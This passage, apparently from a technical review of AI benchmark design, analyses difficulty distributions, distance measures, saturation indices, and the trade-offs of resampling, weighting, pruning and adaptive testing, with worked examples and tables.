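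Adaptive scores also depend more on the calibration. Two models that each get half their questions right may differ greatly in ability, so the evaluator has to compare ability estimates instead of percentages. Fixed benchmarks are easier to rerun and explain, so it is still worth choosing difficulty profiles for them.

### Two distances from a target

Once the designer has chosen a target profile, a single number can summarise how far the pool is from it. The distance that Luo and colleagues used for GSM8K is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the share of questions in each difficulty band. If p is the pool's share in a band, t is the target's share and m is the average of the two, the divergence is

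½ × sum of p × log₂(p / m) + ½ × sum of t × log₂(t / m)

where each sum runs over the bands and a band with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. A pool with 10% easy, 70% medium and 20% hard questions has a divergence of 0.155 from the stress-test target of 0%, 40% and 60%.

The divergence does not depend on the order of the bands. Suppose the target for a 90-question pool is 30 questions in each band. One pool has 45 easy, 15 medium and 30 hard questions, and another has 45 easy, 30 medium and 15 hard. Both have a divergence of 0.033, but reaching the target means making 15 easy questions one band harder in the first pool and two bands harder in the second.

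Sun and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to produce the target profile. When the pool and the target have the same number of points, the evaluator can simply sort both lists from easy to hard, pair them in order, and average the differences. If neighbouring bands are one unit apart, the distance is 15/90, or 0.17, for the first 90-question pool and 0.33 for the second.

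For a uniform target on a scale from 0 to 1, Sun and colleagues divide the scale into as many equal intervals as there are questions and use the midpoints. Five questions should lie at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If they lie at 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 instead, the differences are 0.30, 0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.30, and the distance is their mean, 0.18.

The two measures can give very different results near the edge of a band. If the cut-off between medium and hard is 1.00, a pool with every question at 0.99 and a target with every question at 1.01 have the maximum divergence of 1, but their Wasserstein distance is only 0.02. The divergence is suitable when the evaluator has only rough difficulty labels, such as easy and hard. When the evaluator has estimated difficulties in logits, the Wasserstein distance uses more of that information.

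### How far a mismatch can distort a comparison

Sun and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance limits how misleading a comparison of two models can be. Take the difference between the models' expected scores on the pool, and the difference they would have under the target profile. These two differences can disagree by at most

L × Wasserstein distance

where L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. The reason is that moving a question by some distance changes the gap on it by at most L times that distance, and the Wasserstein distance is the average over the most economical set of moves. If the gap under the target is larger than this limit, the pool must rank the two models in the same order as the target does.

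Under the 1PL model, L is about 0.092 per logit for two models that are one logit apart. A pool half a logit from its target can therefore change the gap between their scores by at most 4.6 percentage points.

The limit is loose for large mismatches. In the earlier example with models of ability 3 and 4, the gap was 2.3 points on a pool of 95 easy and 5 hard questions and 23.3 points on a pool of 5 easy and 95 hard ones. If the hard-heavy pool is the target, 90 of the 100 questions in the other pool would have to become 4.5 logits harder, so the distance is 4.05 and the limit is about 37 points, while the actual distortion was 21. Because 37 is more than 23.3, the theorem does not rule out a reversed ranking, although the 1PL model makes one impossible.

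These limits apply to expected scores. For observed scores, Sun and colleagues add a term for random variation, √(2 log(2/δ) / (nk)), where n is the number of questions, k is the number of attempts per question and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 100 questions, one attempt each and a 5% chance of failure, this term alone is 27 points. With 500 questions, eight attempts each and the same chance of failure, it is 4.3 points.

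The random term is a worst-case guarantee, but the ordinary 95% margin on the difference between two models that each score about 50% on 100 questions is about 14 points. Even so, luck can easily distort a comparison on a small benchmark more than a modest mismatch does.

The theorem also assumes that the gap between two models depends only on difficulty. If one model is better at geometry and the other at algebra, two pools with identical difficulty profiles (a Wasserstein distance of zero) can still rank the models differently.

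### Is a uniform profile neutral?

Sun and colleagues propose spreading questions evenly over the difficulty scale when a benchmark has no stated purpose. They support this with a worst-case argument. Suppose model A leads model B by a known amount on average across the scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties A is ahead. A's lead on a benchmark with a uniform profile always equals that average, but on a benchmark with any other profile it could be smaller.

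For example, suppose A's average lead is 10 points, and a designer puts 70% of the questions in the easier half of the scale. In the worst case, A is 80 points behind on the easier half and 100 points ahead on the harder half. A would then be 26 points behind on the designer's benchmark, but 10 points ahead if the questions were split evenly between the two halves.

Sun and colleagues describe the uniform profile as a reasonable default, not the best choice for every purpose. Even the case for a default is weaker than it looks, because the proof starts from a known lead averaged evenly over the difficulty scale, which already treats equal stretches of the scale as equally important. If the average gave hard questions twice the weight of easy ones, the same proof would lead to a profile with twice as many hard questions.

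Whether questions are evenly spread depends on the unit of difficulty. Suppose the scale runs from −4 to 4 logits. An even spread in logits puts 25% of the questions within one logit of the centre. A designer could instead measure difficulty by the failure rate of a model with ability 0 and spread the questions evenly over that. Both scales have the same easiest and hardest points and rank questions in the same order, but the second spread would put 48% of the questions within one logit of the centre.

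The difference is even larger when difficulty is measured by human working time. For tasks that take from 1 minute to 16 hours, an even spread over the logarithm of time puts half the tasks below 31 minutes, while an even spread over minutes puts only 3% there. Each profile is uniform on its own scale, and the theorem provides no reason to prefer either.

The worst case, in which a model leads by 100 points on hard questions and trails by 80 on easy ones, is also very strange and cannot occur under the 1PL model. A designer could reasonably guard against a different worst case, such as the largest standard error for any ability between −4 and 4. With 20 questions at each of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, that error is 0.365 logits. With 26 at each end and 16 at each of the three middle levels, it falls to 0.348. An even spread is therefore not the safest choice for every definition of the worst case,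 though the improvement here is small.

Sun and colleagues also rescale each benchmark so that its easiest question is at 0 and its hardest at 1. This can hide bunching, because the questions are then compared with an even spread over their own range instead of the full scale. The five questions between 0.40 and 0.60 were 0.18 from uniform, but rescaling moves them to 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, and the distance falls to 0.06.

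Stretching also makes the result depend heavily on the most extreme questions, whose difficulties are hardest to estimate. Suppose 99 questions are evenly spaced from −1 to 1 logits. After stretching, their distance from uniform is about 0.003. Adding one question at 4 logits squeezes the other 99 into the lowest two-fifths of the scale and raises the distance to 0.29.

A designer can avoid both problems by setting the ends of the scale in advance, at the lowest and highest abilities the benchmark should measure, and keeping them there when questions are added or removed. The five bunched questions then stay 0.18 from uniform, and one very hard question among a hundred changes the distance by at most about 0.01.

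## Telling whether poor spread is why a benchmark is saturated

The leading models can tie on a benchmark because its questions are poorly spread in difficulty, but also because the pool is too small, the models saw the questions in training, or the answer key is wrong. These problems need different fixes, and adding harder questions solves only some of them.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation by how tightly the top five models cluster. They divide the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, by an estimate of its standard error, then convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

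R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

index = exp(−R²)

Here m is a discounted number of questions, by default the square root of the real number, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and without the discount the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high, and at least 0.9 as very high. The index reaches 0.7 only when the gap is smaller than about 0.6 times its estimated standard error.

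The discount can decide the result. Suppose the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 90% on 1,000 questions.

| Treatment of the 1,000 questions | Standard error of the gap (points) | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as 1,000 (no discount) | 1.2 | 0.003 | Very low |
| Count as about 32 (default) | 7.0 | 0.83 | High |
| Count as 1 (size ignored) | 39.4 | 0.99 | Very high |

With no discount, the three-point gap is 2.4 times its standard error, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference.

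Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the discount matters across their whole sample. When they removed it, the ranking of benchmarks stayed largely the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. When they ignored size altogether, the correlation was 0.88 and 23% kept the same label. They note that most changes were between neighbouring labels, though the example above skips two. The index is therefore more dependable for ranking benchmarks than for judging whether any one of them is saturated.

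### Results for 60 benchmarks

The sample is 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly taken from developers' model reports. Twenty-nine had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. Benchmark age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors in a joint regression.

Age has a modest effect. The share of benchmarks with a high index rose from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant on its own.

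Part of the effect of benchmark size on the index comes from the formula itself. If the top score is 93% and the fifth is 90%, the index is 0.94 for a benchmark of 100 questions and 0.56 for one of 10,000. Large benchmarks would therefore tend to have lower indices even if their scores were no more spread out. More questions make small differences in score easier to detect, but the regression is not independent evidence of that.

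Private test sets gave no detectable protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. The comparison of answer formats is stronger, with 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks of similar age, and showed no meaningful difference. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older on average, which may account for part of that advantage.

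The researchers recorded each benchmark's size, languages, answer format, known faults and other properties, but not how its questions were spread across difficulty levels. Expert-written benchmarks may last longer because they contain more hard questions or because their questions are less repetitive, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Ties below the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both cases the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, but on a saturated benchmark they are also close to the highest achievable score. A stagnated benchmark may start separating models again after a technical advance.

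The index doesn't distinguish between the two because it doesn't account for the room left above the top score. MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, has an index of 0.92, with top scores between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit contamination, has a higher index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. An evaluator who saw only the two indices would think LiveBench had less room for improvement.

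A plateau below 100% can be a ceiling if the questions have no single right answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to benchmarks grouped by task. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one had a high index. Two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, also had a high index.

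Majumdar attributes the lower plateaus to information missing from the prompt, such as a reader's taste, that no model could supply. Inconsistent grading or a shared weakness of current models would also produce lower plateaus. If missing information is the cause, harder questions of the same kind will not separate the models, because the best answer will still be a matter of opinion.

Models that tie near 100% may also differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulated saturation by separating out the questions that the three best models of an earlier half-year had all solved. A language model compared transcripts of newer models' correct solutions to those questions, two at a time. These comparisons predicted the newer models' ability on the remaining, harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that assumed all the models were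 equally able.

The method was less reliable on earlier models. In science and mathematics, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. It is better suited to showing that models with tied scores differ than to replacing harder questions.

### Mismatch and gaps in 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues report two measures of difficulty spread for each of their 25 benchmarks. The first is the Wasserstein distance from an even spread, described in the previous section. The second is the widest coverage gap, which is the longest stretch of the difficulty scale with no questions. Both are fractions of the range between the benchmark's easiest and hardest questions.

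Ten benchmarks were at least 0.10 from an even spread. ScienceQA was the furthest, at 0.178, followed by MATH-500 at 0.164. Eight had a gap of at least 0.10. In AIME24 and AIME25, each with 30 competition problems, the five widest gaps together covered about half the scale.

Some gaps are inevitable in a small pool. The next table compares the reported gaps with those expected on average if the same number of questions had difficulties drawn uniformly at random.

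| Benchmark | Questions | Widest gap | Expected by chance | Five widest gaps together | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.179 | 0.137 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.217 | 0.109 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.165 | 0.035 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| BBH, five objects | 250 | 0.128 | 0.024 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The gaps in AIME24's difficulty range are about as wide as 30 randomly placed questions would leave. Sun and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that a gap is a real limitation whatever its cause. That is fair, but the right fix depends on the cause. AIME24 mainly needs more questions, at almost any difficulty. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has gaps several times wider than chance would produce, so it needs questions whose difficulty falls within those gaps.

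Coarse measurement can also create gaps. On HumanEval and several other benchmarks, 12 models answered each question four times, so each question's success count can take only 49 values, from 0 to 48. Without a guessing parameter, the 1PL model gives questions with equal counts the same difficulty. The widest gap is therefore at least 1/48 of the scale, or 0.021, however many questions there are. ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, has a widest gap of 0.027, so more attempts per question might shrink it without adding puzzles. HumanEval's widest gap is much too large for coarse measurement alone to explain.

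Neither measure shows whether a benchmark is saturated. Because the hardest question always sits at the top of the scale, the space between it and a stronger model never counts as a gap. Suppose 101 questions are evenly spaced from −2 to 2 logits. The pool has almost no mismatch and no gap wider than 0.01 of that range, yet models of ability 6 and 7 would both score above 99%. To detect saturation, an evaluator has to plot the top models' abilities on the same scale as the questions.

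### Gains that fall inside a gap

Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark can completely miss an improvement that falls inside a gap in its question difficulties. If a model improves only on questions within a range of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's widest gap, no statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate can guarantee more than a 5% chance of detecting the gain, however many times the model attempts each question.

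In the proof, the whole gain falls between two neighbouring questions. The model's chance of success on every question in the benchmark is then the same before and after training, so the results can't show the gain. If the gain covers a range of difficulty wider than the widest gap between neighbouring questions, at least one question must fall inside that range, and enough attempts at it will reveal the gain.

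The number of attempts needed can be very large. With 30 questions and 32 attempts at each, the test used in the proof detects a gain only if the measured success rate on some question rises by more than 63 percentage points. To detect a 20-point gain reliably, it would need well over 320 attempts per question. The test is conservative, and a more sensitive one would need fewer attempts.

Under the theorem's assumptions, performance can jump between neighbouring difficulties. In the proof, the model improves greatly on questions just inside the gap and not at all on those at its edges. This can't happen in IRT, where a gain in ability raises the chance of success at every difficulty.

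Suppose a pool has questions at −1 and 1 logits but none between them, and a model's ability rises from 0 to 0.5 logits. Its chance of success rises by 9 percentage points on the easier questions and 11 on the harder ones, compared with the 12 it would gain on a question of difficulty 0. The gap therefore makes the improvement only slightly harder to detect. If the nearest questions were at −3 and 3, the rises would be only 2 and 3 points.

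The gaps in the survey are probably closer to the narrow case. If the difficulties in AIME24 span 6 logits, its widest gap is about 1.1 logits. A question at either edge would then provide 93% as much information about a model in the middle of the gap as a perfectly matched question would. If the questions discriminate more sharply, with a discrimination of 4 instead of 1, the figure falls to 36%.

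The worst case could still occur if training teaches a single technique that only questions of a certain difficulty require. But such a narrow gain is more likely to be limited to one topic than to one difficulty level, so an evaluator would be more likely to find it by checking results topic by topic.

### Room above the best model

Some newer benchmarks still have plenty of hard questions. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes 820 reasoning problems developed at Meta. The paper estimates their difficulty with a two-parameter IRT model adapted to partial credit, using results from 53 configurations, most of them a model at a particular reasoning setting. The strongest configuration had an ability of about 1.63. The middle 90% of the difficulties ran from −3.3 to 10.3, and the hardest problem had a difficulty of 14.9. No configuration earned full marks on more than about 39%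 of the problems.

GIM clearly has headroom, but the figure of 14.9 should not be taken literally. The scoring limits how strongly a complete failure can count, so a question's difficulty can be 13 logits above the best model's ability only if its estimated slope is fairly flat. A slope that flat makes the difficulty estimate unstable.

Some of the hardest questions may also be faulty. Two rounds of expert review make this less likely, but the best group of people working with AI tools reached an ability of only 1.73, so their results provide little evidence that the hardest questions can be solved.

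How hard a new benchmark should be depends on when its makers need it to separate models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the strongest models start at 0.1% to 10% accuracy, and describes a benchmark that starts at 80% as already dead. It also cites SWE-bench creator Ofir Press's advice to write questions so hard that models three times better than today's would still score zero.

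Such a benchmark is almost useless at first. If two models score 2% and 4% on 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points. About 580 questions would be needed to make the difference twice its standard error. GIM avoids this by mixing its very hard questions with easier ones, so it can rank current models and still leave room for better models.

### Whether poor spread causes saturation

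The argument that poor spread causes saturation rests mainly on arithmetic. Under the 1PL model, a test-taker of ability 0 is expected to score 50% both on a pool of 100 questions at difficulty 0 and on a pool of 20 questions at each of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. An expected score of 95% requires an ability of 2.9 on the first pool and 5.3 on the second.

The spread-out pool lasts longer because it contains harder questions, not because its difficulties are evenly spread. A pool with all 100 questions at difficulty 4 would last even longer, until models reached an ability of 6.9, although it would be a poor test of today's weaker models. A shortage of questions at or above the level of the top models is the form of poor spread that matters most for saturation.

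*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds a similar argument into an economic model. It assumes that a question separates leading models best when its difficulty matches their ability, which implies that as models improve, a benchmark's useful questions are increasingly the hard ones. IRT supports the assumption, but the paper does not test the conclusion on benchmark results.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) come closest to an experiment in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They tested six language models at successive stages of training, choosing questions to suit each model's estimated ability at that stage. They measured saturation by the rank correlation between score and training progress, which is 1 if scores rise at every stage. With ten questions per benchmark, the correlation was 0.76 for their method and 0.48 for an earlier method of choosing a small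 set of questions. With 100 questions, it was 0.85 for their method and 0.69 for a different earlier method.

Matching questions to ability therefore seems to make progress more visible. But the method also replaces percentage scores with IRT abilities and favours questions with high discrimination, so difficulty may not explain all of the improvement. Both ceilings and random noise affect the measure. The experiment followed single models through training, rather than tracking the leading models on a fixed benchmark over several years.

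*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) examined how the distribution of scores changes as a test gains harder questions. On its nine subtests, scores bunched near the maximum when the researchers used only the first third of the questions, and approached a bell curve when they used all of them. The later questions were harder, but adding them also made the test longer, which may have contributed to the change. The researchers plotted averages from repeated resampling, and such averages come closer to a bell curve as the number of questions grows, even if difficulty stays the same.

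No published study appears to have built similar benchmarks with different difficulty spreads and tracked how quickly each one saturated, so the claim that poor spread causes saturation is an inference from IRT and indirect evidence. The inference is strong when a benchmark lacks hard questions, but weak when its only fault is an uneven difficulty profile or a modest gap.

### Checking the causes in order

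An evaluator can save effort by first checking for the causes that existing results can reveal. Checking pool size, headroom and gaps requires only the response matrix and a fitted difficulty scale. Checking for contamination, faulty questions and mastery usually requires new questions or expert review. Several causes may be present at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

The sign that a benchmark has too few questions is a gap between the top models that is small compared with its ordinary (unpaired) standard error, while their scores are well below the ceiling. LiveBench's top five models were 1.1 points apart at about 79%. With 1,000 questions, that gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and it would take more than 11,000 questions for the gap to be twice its standard error. Because the models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually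 gives a smaller standard error and is worth trying before writing new questions.

A benchmark has **too little headroom** when nearly every question is below the top models' ability level and all of them solve most of the pool. METR's task suite was close to this point when Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on most of its longest tasks. Adding more questions of the same kind would help, but it would take many of them, because a question four logits too easy gives only about a fourteenth as much information as one matched to the models' ability.

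**A gap in difficulty at the top models' level** can make their scores nearly tie, because they solve almost all the questions below the gap and almost none above it. Suppose a pool has 80 questions at difficulty −1 and 20 at difficulty 9. Models of ability 4 and 5 would score 79.6% and 80.2%, which looks like stagnation. If the 20 hard questions were at 4.5 instead, the scores would be 87% and 92%. A gap far below the top models' level cannot explain why they tie.

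**Contamination.** Models that saw the questions in training do better on them than on unseen questions of the same difficulty. GIM has 615 public problems and 205 private ones so that a model's scores on the two sets can be compared. All the problems were private when Patel and colleagues ran their tests, so the differences they found show how much the two scores vary without contamination. The median difference was 0.13 logits, and 95% of the differences were below about 0.45.

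They plan to review any model whose difference exceeds twice its standard error. Judging from the margins of error on their leaderboard, that threshold would be about 0.12 logits for a typical model, which is low enough to flag many uncontaminated models. A threshold near 0.45 logits would wrongly flag far fewer, but it would miss mild contamination.

If **faulty questions** are why a benchmark is saturated, the top models' remaining errors fall on the same few questions, often with the same supposedly wrong answer, and success on those questions has little or no correlation with overall ability. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 97%. Tests that rejected correct solutions contributed to the plateau on SWE-bench Verified. Experts need to check the suspect questions, since a very hard question can produce similar statistics. *AI Evaluation Should Require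 Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that question-level statistics let maintainers repair a benchmark without replacing all of it.

If a benchmark is saturated because models have mastered the skill it tests, the top models also solve newly written, private questions across the whole range of difficulty it was meant to cover. Akhtar and colleagues regard this kind of saturation as a sign of progress. Harder questions would then measure a more demanding skill, and the evaluator has to decide whether that skill is worth measuring or the old benchmark can be retired.

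## Reshaping by resampling, and why it shrinks the dataset

The easiest way to change a difficulty profile is to keep some existing questions and drop others. Luo and colleagues argue that this works badly for a pool like MMLU's College Chemistry part, where most questions are of medium difficulty. If the target is a stress test, they write, naive resampling can only remove surplus medium questions, which drastically shrinks the dataset. They don't prove this, but a short proof shows that some loss is unavoidable and that its size depends on which difficulty band is scarcest relative to the target.

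### The largest subset that fits the target

Let N be the number of questions in the pool, n_b the number in difficulty band b, and t_b the share of questions that the target profile gives to that band. A subset of m questions that matches the target has m × t_b questions in band b. The pool has only n_b of them, so m cannot exceed n_b / t_b. Since this holds for every band that the target uses, the largest matching subset has

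m = the smallest value of n_b / t_b

questions, apart from rounding. The pool's shares and the target's shares both add up to 1. If the two profiles differ, at least one band must therefore have a larger share in the target than in the pool, so t_b > n_b / N. Rearranging gives n_b / t_b < N for that band, which makes the subset smaller than the pool.

A hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions has 200 easy, 650 medium and 150 hard ones. The table shows how each band limits the size of the resampled dataset for two target distributions.

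| Band | Questions in the pool | Limit for 0% easy, 40% medium, 60% hard | Limit for equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | None | 600 |
| Medium | 650 | 1,625 | 1,950 |
| Hard | 150 | 250 | 450 |

The stress test can have only 250 questions, 100 medium and 150 hard, so the designer discards three-quarters of the pool. An equal split across the three bands leaves 450 questions, 150 from each. The number of hard questions limits the size of both sets, so adding medium questions to the pool would not make either set larger.

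Resampling loses fewer questions when the target is closer to the pool. A target of 20% easy, 60% medium and 20% hard leaves 750 questions. A designer can also accept an imperfect match to keep more questions. With neighbouring bands one unit apart, the full pool has a Wasserstein distance of 0.65 from the stress-test target. Keeping all 150 hard questions and 150 medium ones gives 300 questions at a distance of 0.10. Keeping the same hard questions and 350 medium ones gives 500 at a distance of 0.30.

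### Using hard questions more than once

Drawing questions with replacement restores the number of questions. To build a stress test of 1,000 questions, the designer could take 400 different medium questions and include each of the 150 hard ones four times. The difficulty profile then matches the target, but the copies add no evidence, because if the model answers each hard question once, all four copies get the same score.

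The evaluator may mistakenly calculate the margin of error as if there were 1,000 separate questions. If every question has a variance of 0.25, the maximum for a right-or-wrong answer, the standard error would seem to be 0.016 when it is really 0.026, so the stated margin would be about 40% too narrow.

Running the model afresh on each copy helps somewhat because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it does not average out the differences between questions. If each source of variation accounts for half the variance, four attempts at each of the 150 hard questions are worth as much as single attempts at 240 questions, not 600. Unlimited attempts would be worth only 300.

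### Weighting the bands

Instead of discarding medium questions, the evaluator can keep them all and weight the results. The score is the model's proportion correct in each band, multiplied by that band's target share and added up. If every question has the same variance σ², the variance of this score is

σ² × sum of t_b² / n_b

An unweighted score on n questions has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted questions that would give the same precision:

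effective sample size = 1 / (sum of t_b² / n_b)

For the stress test, the sum is 0.4² / 650 + 0.6² / 150, or about 0.00265, so the effective sample size is about 378. For equal thirds, the effective sample size is about 682, compared with 450 questions in the matching subset.

| Method | Different questions used | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool, original profile | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
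| Stress test, matching subset | 250 | 250 | 0.032 |
| Stress test, hard questions repeated four times | 550 | 357 | 0.026 |
| Stress test, weighted bands | 800 | 378 | 0.026 |

The full pool has the smallest standard error, but its score can be far from the one the designer wants because its mix of difficulties is different. A model that succeeds on 90% of the easy questions, 50% of the medium and 20% of the hard would score 53.5% on the full pool and 32% under the stress-test profile the designer is aiming for, a difference of 21.5 points.

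Under the equal-variance assumption, weighting is at least as precise as using the largest matching subset. That subset has m questions, and m is at most n_b / t_b in every band, so t_b / n_b is at most 1/m, and so is the sum of t_b² / n_b. An evaluator who already has answers to all the questions therefore gains no precision by discarding some.

Weighting cannot make up for the shortage of hard questions, though. Even with an unlimited supply of medium questions, the effective sample size would be only about 417 (150 / 0.6²). Weighting also cannot represent a target band that has no questions.

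Weighting also magnifies the effect of faulty questions. In the stress test, each hard question counts for 0.4% of the score instead of 0.1%. If 15 of the 150 hard questions have wrong answer keys, a perfect model loses 6 points instead of 1.5. Experts should therefore check the hard questions before the evaluator increases their weight.

Reaching the stress-test profile with 1,000 equally weighted questions takes 600 hard ones, so the designer would have to write 450 and could then drop 250 medium questions and all the easy ones. Combining new questions with weights takes less writing. If the designer keeps all 650 medium questions, 328 new hard ones are enough for an effective sample size of 1,000. Luo and colleagues' system, RefineLab, both writes new questions and removes surplus ones.

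### When a smaller pool is good enough

A large pool can shrink and still give precise scores. If a pool of 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, had the same profile as the hypothetical one, the matching subset would have 3,500 questions, and the standard error of a score would be at most 0.8 percentage points. With 250 questions, two models tested independently must differ by about 9 points before the gap is twice its standard error. A subset of that size is large enough to distinguish a weak model from a strong one but too small to rank models with similar scores.

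The loss also depends on which models the designer wants to measure. Suppose the easy, medium and hard questions of the hypothetical pool have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 logits, and responses follow the 1PL model. For a model of ability 3, cutting the pool from 1,000 questions to 250 raises the standard error of the ability estimate only from 0.13 to 0.17 logits, because most of the discarded questions were far too easy for it. For a model of ability 0, the standard error more than doubles, from 0.07 to 0.16.

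Sometimes the aim is a smaller benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tests the software that lets models work as coding agents. Each run is expensive, so the paper cuts 350 tasks to 80, ten from each of eight programming-language groups. It divides each group into quarters by the tasks' average success rate in 21 sets of earlier results, then takes two tasks from the easiest quarter, three from each of the two middle quarters and two from the hardest. A search then swaps tasks within quarters until the subset closely reproduces the full benchmark's scores and rankings. The quotas guarantee some tasks from every quarter, but they give the middle half of the tasks 60% of the places.

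A method in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) preserves the original profile more closely. It sorts questions by their 1PL difficulty, divides them into groups of about equal size, and selects the question nearest each group's median difficulty. It then weights each selected question by its group's share of the benchmark. A designer who wanted a new profile could use the target profile's shares as weights instead, but one question per group would still provide little evidence about a band that counts for most of the score.

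### Pruning toward an even spread

Sun and colleagues prune with a method they call quantile matching, which needs no difficulty bands. The designer chooses k, the number of questions to keep, and divides the target profile into k parts of equal probability. The midpoint of each part is a target difficulty. The method goes through these targets from easy to hard and picks the unused question closest to each.

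For instance, ten questions might have difficulties of 0.05, 0.12, 0.28, 0.33, 0.35, 0.49, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. To keep five with an even spread, the method selects the questions closest to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which are 0.12, 0.28, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.95. The distance from an even spread falls from 0.082 to 0.040, but the dataset shrinks by half. The subset still has a gap around 0.7 because the pool has no questions there.

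Sun and colleagues tried this on eight mathematics benchmarks. They ranked 12 models by their scores on each pruned benchmark and compared that ranking with one based on average scores on the full versions of the other seven. As a baseline, they also pruned each benchmark at random to the same size 30 times.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, full | Rank correlation, random pruning | Rank correlation, quantile matching | Distance from even spread, before and after matching |
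|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva-Math | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.790 | 0.122 → 0.005 |
| MATH-500 | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.164 → 0.099 |
| Gaokao2023en | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.951 | 0.088 → 0.029 |
| AIME24 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.077 → 0.019 |
| AIME25 | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.972 | 0.079 → 0.020 |
| AIME26 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.085 → 0.017 |
| AMC23 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.089 → 0.025 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.064 → 0.008 |
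| Average | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.096 → 0.028 |

Quantile matching raised the average correlation from 0.890 to 0.930, while random pruning raised it only to 0.895. Minerva-Math accounted for 60% of the total gain from quantile matching, and three benchmarks did not improve. Without Minerva-Math, the average rose from 0.932 to 0.950. Even random pruning helped on Minerva-Math, which suggests that some models had nearly tied on the full benchmark and happened to be ranked in an order that lowered the correlation.

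With only 12 models, the correlation is also sensitive to small changes in order. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.007, so the typical gain outside Minerva-Math is equivalent to two or three such swaps.

The same 12 models set the difficulties and supplied the rankings. This overlap is a limited concern because 1PL difficulties don't depend on which models answered correctly, so the method could not favour questions because particular models had solved them. A test on models not used in the calibration would still be more convincing.

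Sun and colleagues report these correlations without saying how many questions each subset kept, so it is hard to judge how many were discarded to get the improvement. The results of random pruning suggest that the subsets of the three AIME sets, which have 30 questions each, kept roughly ten. Random pruning increased their distance from an even spread from about 0.08 to between 0.11 and 0.13, as expected for subsets of that size. After quantile matching, MATH-500 was still 0.099 from an even spread, probably because the method had to keep more questions than were available in the sparse parts of the difficulty scale.

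The experiment supports pruning as a way to make one mathematics benchmark agree better with others. It doesn't show that an even spread of difficulty is the reason, since pruning may have helped by removing questions that were too easy to separate the models.

### Choosing questions for each model

Adaptive testing keeps every question in the pool but gives each model only the most informative ones. Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking uses a 2PL model, fitted to the results of 102 language models, to choose the questions and score the answers.

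In their experiment on models in training, Hofmann and colleagues used six benchmarks and 61 to 94 saved versions of each model. To see which part of the method mattered, they also tried random questions, scored either by percentage correct or by IRT ability. "Rank distance" in the table is the gap between a model's predicted and true rank on a related benchmark. "Unevenness" is roughly the total up-and-down movement of the score during training divided by its net change, so a steady rise gives about 1.

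| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 500 questions | Unevenness, 10 questions | Unevenness, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptive questions predicted ranks almost as well as 500 random ones scored by percentage. With 500 questions, most of the improvement in prediction came from IRT scoring, while only adaptive selection made the training curves smoother.

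The number of questions can also vary with the model. In one run, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

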